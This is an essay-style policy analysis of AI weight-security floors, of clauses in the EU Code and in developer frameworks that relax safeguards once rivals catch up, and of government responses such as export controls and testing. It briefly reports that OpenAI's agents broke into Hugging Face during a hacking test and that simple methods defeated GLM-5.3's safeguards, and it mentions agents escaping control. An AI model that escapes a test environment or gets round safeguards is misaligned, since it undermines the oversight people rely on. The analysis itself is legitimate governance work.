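The case for a shared floor is strongest for containment, because a failure harms outsiders and a non-signatory's carelessness doesn't undo the benefit. It is weakest for research secrets, since companies already want to protect them and a less careful competitor can leak the same methods. Tampering falls between the two. Banerjee and Aarne agree that companies have a reputational interest in preventing it, but they doubt that market incentives will lead companies to fund the research and engineering required.

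Competition also discourages companies from spending enough on security. Many of the measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend slow research, and OpenAI says its controls before the break-in were a compromise between security and usefulness. A company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind. A shared pledge removes that disadvantage among its signatories, but competitors outside it can still move faster. This can put pressure on signatories to weaken these protections, even where non-signatories don't directly reduce the protections' benefit.

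The July break-in is evidence that self-interest isn't enough. OpenAI had valuable research and a reputation to protect, yet it let the hacking test continue after the June alert. It had also signed the Seoul commitments and the European code, so signing wasn't enough either. The weight-security promises in those texts barely cover the risk of agents escaping. The White House accord addresses that risk directly, but OpenAI signed it two months after the break-in, and nobody can enforce it.

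## Safety rules that loosen when others catch up

Competition can push a company to weaken its protections quietly. Several of the rules that leading developers follow also explicitly let a developer do less once someone else has a comparable model. These clauses differ in what triggers them and how much they relax the requirements.

### The European exemption

Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice sets out security duties, and two sentences limit them. The first exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The second ends a signatory's duties for a model once the model's weights are public or securely deleted. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* carried the same wording in August 2026.

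The exemption is narrow in some ways. The closed model has to be less capable than the published one, so a model that only matches it still needs protection. A single published model has to outdo it, so a signatory can't point to one model that is better at hacking and another that is better at biology. Only downloadable models count, so a rival's badly guarded closed model doesn't trigger the exemption.

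The exemption is broad in other ways. It applies regardless of who published the better model, whether they signed anything or whether they tested it for dangerous abilities. It also removes the whole commitment, which covers unauthorised access as well as theft. Removing the protection makes sense for theft but not for tampering, which harms a model's users however good the free alternatives are.

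The sentence on publication doesn't specify who has to publish, so read literally, it also ends the duties when a thief posts the files online. This makes some sense, because no security measure could bring the files back. The duties continue after a secret theft.

The developer of an exempt model must still follow the rest of the chapter. It has to assess the model's risks, apply safety measures and report to the AI Office, including about serious incidents. The AI Office warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Act may still require what the Code exempts. The exemption may save a company little if it runs old and new models on the same systems, because it has to secure those systems for the new ones anyway.

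### Opus 4.5 against Kimi K2.6

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no official role in the Code, but it can illustrate how the exemption might work. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. If the exemption were based on this index, Anthropic's security duties for Opus 4.5 would have lapsed after 147 days at the latest.

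Kimi K2.6 also scored higher than closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which have all accepted the Code's security chapter.

| Closed model | Developer | Score | Age when Kimi K2.6 came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 150.9 | 124 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 256 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 | 147 days |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 149.7 | 158 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 148.7 | 34 days |
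| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 285 days |

In January, Grok 4 had already fallen below Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model. The leading closed models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and Opus 4.6 (155.3), scored safely above it. The exemption therefore applies to older and smaller models first, and a developer's best model stays protected as long as open-weight models trail it.

Kimi K2.6 scores 1.7 points higher than Opus 4.5, a gain that closed frontier models make in about six weeks at their recent pace. But Epoch's ranges for the two models overlap heavily, from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and from 147.3 to 157.3 for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 could well be the more capable model.

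A single index also hides differences between kinds of task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks but not on its simulated network. A signatory that relied on the narrow tasks would come much closer to an exemption than one that relied on the simulated network.

### Who decides that a model is inferior

Commitment 6 does not specify a benchmark, a margin of error or who judges. The signatory first decides which measures to apply, and the AI Office can then assess whether it complied. Unless the Office sets a test, a signatory can interpret "inferior" in several ways.

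Opus 4.5 qualifies if the word means having a lower average score. But if it means being worse at everything, hardly any model will ever qualify, because a good closed model usually keeps an advantage somewhere. The word could also mean that the closed model is worse at every ability that makes theft dangerous, such as hacking or helping with weapons.

The third reading best fits the purpose of Commitment 6, which is to keep the risks of theft and unauthorised access acceptable. It also requires the most work, because the signatory would have to test the published model for dangerous abilities and not just look up its score. But anyone can download that model, so the tests are at least possible, and outsiders could repeat them.

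Even good tests of today's models could miss how capable a stolen model might become with further training. Further training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and a thief could also train a stolen Opus 4.5 further. It therefore matters which model is the better starting point for that training, and neither the index nor the wording of the exemption settles this.

Signatories also have a commercial reason not to claim the exemption, since they would have to tell a regulator that a product they charge for is worse than a free one. This may keep claims rare, but it won't make them more accurate.

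### Google's framework from version 2.0 to 3.1

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not refer to competitors' models when assessing risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, did so twice. Google wrote in the overview that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It also reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from others already widely available.

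Google removed the "may depend" sentence in September 2025. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google instead writes that its measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This changes the subject from what Google would do to how effective its measures would be. A company can still take precautions that it believes achieve little alone.

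Version 3.1 still lets Google adjust security levels, but the test has changed. Version 2.0 required that the comparable models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", while version 3.1 requires that they have weaker security. Under the old test, a harmless record was evidence that an ability isn't very dangerous. Now a rival's poor security is evidence that protecting Google's own model would achieve little. If criminals used a rival's poorly secured model in a devastating attack, the old wording would have ruled out that model as a reason to relax security, but the new wording would still allow it.

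Google's clause is also wider than the European exemption because it isn't limited to downloadable models. A closed model that anyone can use through a service could trigger the clause if its developer guards the weights badly. The reasoning behind the clause doesn't support going this far, because such a developer removes only part of the benefit of better security. Google could still cite it as a reason to do less.

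Version 3.1 also lists grounds on which Google can accept a lower level of security than it recommends. One is that the existing protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, which is easy to achieve if those developers have poor security. Another is that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well their safeguards work. It doesn't consider other models when it assesses whether its own might evade human control or greatly accelerate AI research. This distinction is sensible because another developer's careless release doesn't make Google's model easier to control.

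Some changes have made the rules stricter. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for models with dangerous hacking or weapons-related abilities from RAND's SL2 to what Google calls SL2+. SL2+ adds defences against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development. If the ability is in hacking or biology, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate protections.

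OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the framework's April 2025 version, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

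OpenAI measures the help a model gives in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change whether an OpenAI model counts as High. It can change only the safeguards that a High rating requires. If the baseline were updated over time, each new release would raise the bar for calling a model dangerous.

The last of the four conditions is weak when the rival has published its weights, because a closed service with any monitoring is more protective than a file that anyone can download and alter. The main restraint is therefore the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Public notice at least lets outsiders challenge the judgement. Williams and colleagues add that OpenAI has promised to share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

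Relaxing the Preparedness Framework would not by itself relax OpenAI's duties under European or Californian law. The company describes how it meets those duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that approach goes beyond what the law requires.

### Anthropic, Meta and others

Anthropic broadened its clause over time. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, according to Williams and colleagues, the company could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then push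 for US regulation to reduce the overall risk.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's did not require the other developer to release anything. A rival's unreleased model could be enough, even though outsiders would struggle to judge its abilities or safeguards. The clause was still in the May 2025 policy, but Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, so the older wording shows how its approach developed, not what it would do now.

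Meta's risk threshold itself depends on what other models can do. Under its February 2025 framework, a model counts as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If another available model would serve an attacker just as well, Meta's model falls below the threshold, however dangerous it is. Meta then has no need to loosen its strictest requirement, because that requirement never applied to the model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

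In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, six of which explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models. Microsoft considers what its model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether its model provides material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may include other companies' models.

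| Rule | What triggers it | What loosens | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A more capable downloadable model | All of Commitment 6 for the weaker model | None beyond the comparison |
| Google, April 2026 | Similar public models with weaker security | The recommended security level | Google's judgement of the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | The safeguards required | Public notice and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
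| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards required | A push for US regulation |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model that would enable the same catastrophe | Whether the model counts as critical | Unclear |

### One release, many signatories

A single open-weight release can trigger several of these clauses at once. In the ECI example, one release from Moonshot, which had signed neither international pledge, would have lifted security duties from models at four signatories. The four would not have needed to agree with each other or with Moonshot's decision to publish.

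Relaxing security is harmless if the published model really is better in every way that matters to a thief, and mistakes are the main danger. Suppose five signatories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a published model is better than their own. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one relaxes its security by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, but the chance that all five do so is only 0.001%. If all five rely on the same public index, the chance of any mistake falls to 10%, but all five make the same mistake when it happens.

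The second case would leave thieves with five poorly guarded models to choose from. If that undid the improvement from a better floor, the chance of at least one theft in the earlier example would rise from about 10% back to 18%.

One company's decision to relax its policy can also trigger another's. OpenAI's clause requires a release but not an open-weight one, and Google's clause counts any similar public model with weaker security. If an outsider's release led one signatory to relax its protections, a second signatory could cite both companies. Each might satisfy its own conditions while average protection kept falling. Williams and colleagues warn that protection could drop suddenly in this way after a single defection, or through a series of small reductions that nobody notices. The European exemption is safer in this respect, because a signatory's carelessness can't trigger it unless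 the weights become public.

A signatory could in principle also trigger the exemption itself, ending its security duties for an old closed model by publishing the weights of a better one. The Code does not exclude a developer's own releases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on the ECI, above the company's closed GPT-4.1 at 137.6. That release made no difference, because DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 had already reached 142.2.

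### The case for doing less

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses by appealing to marginal risk. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that relaxing its own rules would add little risk once another developer had passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI argued that another developer's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI can reduce the risk by itself.

The effort saved can be large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure doesn't measure the overhead of weight security, because the monitoring does more than prevent theft. But it shows why companies care whether their competitors carry similar overhead. Security staff who stop guarding an outdated model can also spend their time on a newer one, where a theft would do more harm.

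A published exit clause may also make a pledge more durable. A company that expects to be the only one following expensive rules might refuse to sign, or might sign and quietly ignore them. If it states in advance when it would relax the rules, outsiders can check whether those conditions hold. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's clause, which requires a public announcement, and weakest for Meta's, under which a model can fall below the strictest threshold without one.

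### The case against

Critics object that these clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company published it. Williams and colleagues compare the approach to an aviation company asking a regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor has caused more deaths. They contrast it with the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The transport rule also compares a product with others, but does so to prevent standards from falling.

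The aviation comparison is strong for some risks and weak for others. One airline's crashes don't make another airline's passengers less likely to die. Similarly, tampering or an agent's escape during tests at one developer doesn't reduce the same risk at another. Theft is different, because a criminal can use a free model to attack the same victims if it is as useful as the stolen one.

A company often can't establish whether a rival's model justifies looser safety rules. Williams and colleagues divide the decision into three judgements, about the rival's capabilities, its safeguards and the effect on total risk. Developers find capabilities hard to judge even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Public claims about a rival's model may be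 exaggerated, and a rival may keep its safeguards secret.

Open-weight models are easier to judge than closed ones because a signatory can run them for as long as it likes and knows that nobody is protecting the weights from theft. This makes the European exemption easier to defend than clauses that compare a company with a closed competitor, whose security outsiders can rarely inspect.

The effect on total risk is still uncertain. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second careless release adds to the harm from the first. They also note that an attacker could combine two models with slightly different strengths and do more harm than with either alone. The risk from combining models also applies to theft, and a test that compares the closed model with one published model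 at a time will miss it.

### What companies did in 2026

GLM-5.3 has strong hacking abilities and easily defeated safeguards, so it looks like the kind of release OpenAI's clause describes. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model has High hacking ability if it can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have argued that the conditions for an adjustment were nearly met.

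OpenAI instead announced tighter safeguards. By 18 August 2026, days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI had publicly committed to rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and a two-week pause in some training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which called for even stricter safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections at every stage, from isolated test environments to monitoring after release.

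These decisions don't properly test the clause. OpenAI was responding to its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face and to a model it considered more dangerous than any it had built before. A rival's model at the High level would not have justified weaker protection for one at the Critical level. The clause is more likely to matter for OpenAI's older or smaller models. OpenAI could keep, change or drop the clause when it finishes the rewrite.

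Outsiders would probably learn if OpenAI used its clause, because it has promised to announce any adjustment. But a signatory could use the European exemption to stop applying the security measures to an old model without the public noticing, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary".

By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for rules that would reduce its need for such a clause. It called on leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI argued partly that this would keep careful companies from losing out commercially. It pointed to its own pause in September, when it had stopped training and testing its most powerful models, which weakened its competitive position.

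## What can be done about developers outside the floor

An agreement among leading developers, such as the one OpenAI wants, would not bind a company that refuses to join. Governments can act without that company's consent. They can pass binding laws, require tests before release, act against distillation, limit chip sales, negotiate with each other, and help people prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities. Each of these measures can help by extending the security floor to more developers, lengthening the lag between open and closed models, or making the floor less necessary by reducing the harm a stolen or published model can do.

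### Laws that apply without a signature

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 covers models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. Moonshot has not signed the Code of Practice, but it has the same duties as Anthropic for any such model it offers in the EU.

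Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from Article 55. The Act spares open-source models some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. It doesn't forbid publishing the weights. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a dangerous model, but a recall can't reach copies on other people's computers, so the law is most effective before release.

Governments can stop closed models much more easily than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government could get Kimi K3 switched off this way. It would have to require a licence before the weights were published,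 and in the United States that requirement might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

The European law may also miss some capable models because it presumes systemic risk only when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) says GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. If Z.ai trained its base model on 27 trillion tokens, as it did for GLM-5, the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token gives

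6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴,

which is below the threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts and may have pushed the total above it. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds too, including its capabilities. Unless it does, a model that can build working attacks could escape the strictest duties because it was cheap to train.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ calculations, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for that security. Developers above the computing threshold must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, and letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment. An open release therefore requires a report but not permission. Alibaba and Xiaomi exceed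 the revenue threshold, but on the estimate above, GLM-5.3's base model reached only about a fifteenth of the computing threshold.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Congress may add a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws and would expand incident reporting.

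These laws extend the floor to companies that never signed a pledge, which is most useful when such a company keeps its best model closed. They do little to lengthen the lag, because none of them stops a developer that has completed the required assessments and reports from publishing a capable model.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Going further and restricting open-weight models would have costs, which the American industry argued about publicly in July 2026. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter grew from 25 signatories to more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Google and OpenAI signed, although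 both sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It says customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and altered copies are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that more people can find weaknesses in a model anyone can examine. They add that closed models aren't automatically safe, because attackers can breach them. The risk of a breach is also a reason to protect closed weights better.

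After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for work that a commercial model's safeguards had blocked, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* recounts. This is good evidence for the argument about defence. Closed developers can meet part of this need by giving approved defenders a less restricted model, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. Open models have other professional uses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

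Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes them, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be trained in secret for an army. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, along with models that don't behave as intended, and he thinks open weights can make these risks worse. He proposed stricter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently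 capable models, open or closed.

The two texts agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a ban on open weights, and both favour narrow legal measures against illicit distillation. The letter also supports protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves room for testing without calling for it to be compulsory. They disagree mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

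Each side is more convincing about its own example. A software company can send users a fix for a flaw within days, so defenders gain a lot from a capable model, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Hugging Face's experience therefore supports the letter on hacking but isn't evidence about biology. A single rule for all open-weight models would be wrong for at least one of these two risks.

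Both sides also had commercial motives. AI Central points out that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's business interests. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* notes that Nvidia sells more chips when many companies run their own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's testing proposal is less open to this charge than a ban, because it would cover Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones.

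By late November, a ban looked unlikely. A White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, HuffPost reported. Officials were still considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might persuade some companies to switch, but it would not lengthen the lag or extend the floor, because anyone could still download the models. A ban would also harm security because, as the Open Source Initiative argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, American researchers could no longer inspect models that everyone else could still use.

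### Tests before publication

Mandatory testing would extend the floor to an open publisher's most important decision, whether to release the weights at all. The US government's voluntary review leaves out open-weight models for now, but Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that they may be included later if their abilities jump. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called in July for mandatory tests of the most advanced models.

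An American test would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. The EU can require tests for models offered on its market, but people in Europe can still get copies of models published elsewhere.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed a release without any law requiring it. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. It promised to publish them in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Selected partners would get access first. Z.ai also said only verified users would get the most sensitive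 hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme, and announced an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and help their maintainers find flaws.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the newspaper that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But Z.ai's reasoning differed from Anthropic's. The company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, so it treated the delay as preparation for a release rather than an alternative to one.

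The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) reports. Their licence is stricter than the MIT licence common in open-source software. It requires some hosting companies with revenue above a set threshold to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it. The review can reduce misuse because few people have the hardware to run the model themselves. But it doesn't stop criminals who have their own hardware, since they are unlikely to respect a licence.

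Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, and "trusted access" can't withhold an ability that the published model still has. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods usually got past the released model's safeguards. The delay affected who got the model first much more than what attackers could later do with it.

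How much two weeks helps depends on how fast defenders work. By the earlier repair formula, they can fix 63% of the known flaws in that time if a repair takes two weeks on average, 12% if it takes four months, and 1% if it takes four years. Large software companies with early access could therefore gain a lot, while most volunteer projects would hardly have started.

A staged release adds its delay to the lag, and Z.ai could have chosen a longer delay. But the benefit ends as soon as another company publishes a similar model, and a developer that waits alone also loses users to faster competitors. Chinese developers could avoid both problems by agreeing on a common waiting period for models with strong hacking abilities. That would be a floor for releases, which would suit open-weight developers better than a promise to guard weights.

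### Action against distillation

The US government has discussed punishing distillation, but by November it had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly accessed American models to build Kimi K3. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The government also agreed to share information with American companies to help them stop distillation, Shepard and Eastland report.

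Distillation helps any developer that can get answers from a stronger model, so a successful crackdown would slow both open publishers and closed outsiders. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that training becomes six times as efficient each year. If distillation cuts the computing power an outsider needs to a third, ending distillation completely would add roughly ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months, to the time the outsider takes to match a given model. A partial crackdown that still let distillation halve the computing power needed would add less than three months.

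The partial case is more realistic. Developers can still learn from strong open-weight models, and a company banned under one name can return under another. Sanctions might deter a large company with foreign customers more than a startup with few. To impose them, the government would also have to prove what a developer did, and little of the evidence is public so far. The letter warns that broad rules could catch ordinary uses of distillation, such as a company training a small model on the outputs of its own larger one. Rules aimed at fraudulent accounts and breaches of contract would avoid most of this problem.

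### Limits on chips

Limits on chips work by widening the gap in computing power. At the same rate of progress, each doubling of the gap in training compute adds ln 2 / ln 6 years, or between four and five months, to the time an outsider needs. These limits affect every Chinese developer, including any that trains in secret, which is why Amodei ranks them first. But they can't affect a model that is already public, and they act slowly because developers keep the chips they already have.

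For years, American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

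A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the requirement also applies to chips already installed abroad if their data centre later starts offering such access. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned companies.

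The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 chips would take about eight months to do the 6.5 × 10²⁴ calculations estimated above for GLM-5.3's base model. A developer could therefore rent enough chips for experiments and some post-training without a licence, but would struggle to train a new base model quickly. It could still make considerable progress, because all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

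The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't appear before mid-February 2027.

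American policy on selling chips has also been inconsistent. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending its H200 chips to China. In November, lawmakers were trying to attach stricter chip rules to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If Chinese chips improve quickly, export limits will stop lengthening the lag sooner.

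### Talks between governments

An agreement between the United States and China could cover both the leading closed developers and most of the leading open publishers, which neither country's laws can do alone. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

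President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. None of these announcements mentions open releases or the theft of weights.

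The dispute over chips could limit what follows the summit. Days before it, the United States issued its rule on rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Measures that lengthen the lag can therefore make a floor harder to negotiate. Trump also still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

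A narrow agreement on releases would be easier to check than one on security. If both countries promised to test models for help with biological weapons and withhold the dangerous ones, each could download the other's published models and repeat the tests. Neither could easily check how well the other's companies guard unreleased weights unless the other let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Amodei thinks cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. Such an agreement would extend part of the floor and lengthen the lag for one especially dangerous ability, but the talks had not produced one by the end of November.

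### Preparing for the capability to spread

The remaining option is to assume that dangerous abilities will become public and to reduce the harm they can do. Governments could pay people to maintain important open-source software, require faster installation of security updates, and give hospitals and other vulnerable organisations access to good defensive models. Mishcon de Reya likewise argues that institutions have to adapt to powerful AI tools being widely available. Unlike the other measures, these defences need no cooperation from developers, and they also help against attackers who use stolen models or no model at all.

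In the earlier example, with 10 units of harm a month and two months of internal use before release, a lag of seven months means that preventing a theft three months after internal use begins averts 10 × (7 + 2 − 3) = 60 units. If better defences halve the monthly harm, the benefit of preventing the theft falls to 30 units. Shortening the lag to four months has the same effect on that benefit, since 10 × (4 + 2 − 3) is also 30. But a shorter lag doesn't reduce harm, because it only means that the attacker could have downloaded a similar model sooner. Better defences do reduce harm, including harm from published models and from intruders who stay in a developer's systems.

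Defenders still need time to adapt. Mozilla repaired hundreds of Firefox flaws while few attackers had a comparable model, and slower organisations would need more time before attackers got one. Defenders also need access to capable models. Z.ai's Open Source Shield and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both help defenders find flaws, but neither supplies enough people to check the reports and install the repairs. Public money could pay for those people, who would still be useful if the restrictions on developers failed.

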